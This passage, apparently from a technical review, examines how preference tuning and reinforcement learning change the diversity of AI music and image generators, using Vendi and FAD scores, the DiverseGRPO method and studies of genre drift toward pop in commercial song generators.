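Bai and colleagues also measured the Vendi score, using CLAP embeddings of one clip for each of the 2,185 prompts. Tuning on the FAD of individual clips lowered the score by 17.7% on average, while tuning on the FAD of whole sets lowered it by 3.2%.

In the tempo example from the section on listening tests, half the reference recordings are at −1 (slow) and half at +1 (fast). A clip with a steady tempo of m has a FAD of m² + 1, which is lowest at a medium tempo (m = 0), so scoring each clip separately should move them all toward that tempo. Scoring the clips as a set would instead favor the recordings' mix of tempos, because a set with the same mix has a FAD of 0, while a set of only medium-tempo clips has a FAD of 1.

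When the Vendi score was the reward, it rose by 40.84%, but the music became distorted, which can itself make clips differ from one another. Bai and colleagues then chose at random between the Vendi score and the aesthetic score at each training step, and both improved. Listeners didn't rate this version, so the gains in variety and quality were only measured automatically.

These figures cover only variety across prompts. The model could have started repeating itself on each prompt without any effect on them.

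Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *DiverseGRPO* that GRPO led image generators to produce similar faces and camera angles. According to Liu, He and Li (2026) in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the DiverseGRPO method sorts the images made for one prompt into clusters and gives each image a bonus of a constant λ divided by the size of its cluster. The method raised the Vendi score of the images by 13% to 18% with little change in quality. If it were applied to a group of eight workout tracks, six synth-pop and two funk, λ = 0.6 would give each synth-pop track a bonus of 0.1 and each funk track 0.3. A music version would need protection against broken clips, since a track full of static could form its own cluster and get the full 0.6.

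### Lost variety or lost mistakes?

Some of the variety that tuning removes isn't worth keeping. For example, a piano model that sometimes produces silence is more varied than one that never does. In the accompaniment study, the imitation-only model had a Vendi score of 16.4 on the new collection, well above the 11.0 of the real chords, but its chords often clashed with the melody, so part of its variety came from wrong chords.

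We can use the score for real music to estimate how much of the drop in variety was excessive. On the new collection, PPO without the discriminator lowered the Vendi score from 16.4 to 8.0. About two-thirds of that drop brought the score down to the level of real music, and the rest took it below. On the original test melodies, the score fell from 29.5 to 20.8. Real music scored 27.9, so less than a fifth of the drop brought the score to that level. These estimates are rough because two sets can have the same Vendi score but different kinds of variety. PPO could have removed good progressions along with the mistakes.

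The untuned generator is a poor standard for how varied music should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares language models with the text they are meant to resemble and finds that some are too uniform and others too varied. It also cites work in which reinforcement learning made summaries more alike, both for the same prompt and across prompts. Language models therefore risk collapsing into similar outputs, but this is not inevitable.

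Choosing among a generator's outputs doesn't necessarily make them more alike. In Kim and colleagues' best-of-N test, as the number of candidates per prompt (N) rose from 1 to 32, the clips selected for 100 prompts became 39% and 66% more spread out for two generators and stayed about as varied for the two MusicGen models. Selection can raise a clip's probability only by a limited amount, whereas training can keep raising it with every update.

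### Are song generators making music more alike?

Some evidence suggests that commercial song generators favour mainstream styles. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared generated music in regional genres with real tracks. In five of the six genres it examined, Mureka's output was closer to pop and rock than the real tracks were. Suno's opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry, were closer to real pop than to real opera and ghazal.

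A drift towards pop may have nothing to do with preference tuning. A generator trained mostly on pop recordings would probably drift that way without any votes or rewards. To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare the same generator before and after tuning, but Suno doesn't release its untuned models.

Some of the worry comes from musicians' experience. In *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), a study of producers using text-to-music tools, participants mentioned the risk that music would become more alike, and one said that the model handled ethnic genres poorly. These are informed opinions, but the producers couldn't tell which stage of training was responsible.

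Comparing finished generators from different years wouldn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that some language models lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. LeVo 2 was fine-tuned on its highest-scoring songs before any preference training, which could also have narrowed its output. The published comparison of its training methods covers musicality, genre match and lyric accuracy, which could all improve even if every pop song used the same chord progression.

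A company that has all the versions of its model could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It could generate 20 songs for each of 200 prompts after every training stage, then calculate a Vendi score for each prompt's 20 songs and another for a set with one song per prompt. Real songs that fit the same prompts would show how much variety to expect. Listeners would have to check the results, because an encoder may treat two songs as different when they differ only in their mix.

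*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) examined a large collection of songs from Suno and Udio and found clusters of themes in the prompts, tags and lyrics. Because the analysis focused on text, it describes what users request, not how similar the resulting songs sound. Users can also make a collection more uniform by keeping the same kinds of songs, even when the generator offers variety.

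*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Something similar could happen across competing song generators. DiffRhythm+ and JAM, for example, both use SongEval scores as a reward. If one kind of chorus scores higher, tuning could make it more common in both generators, and testing either one alone wouldn't show that they were becoming more alike.
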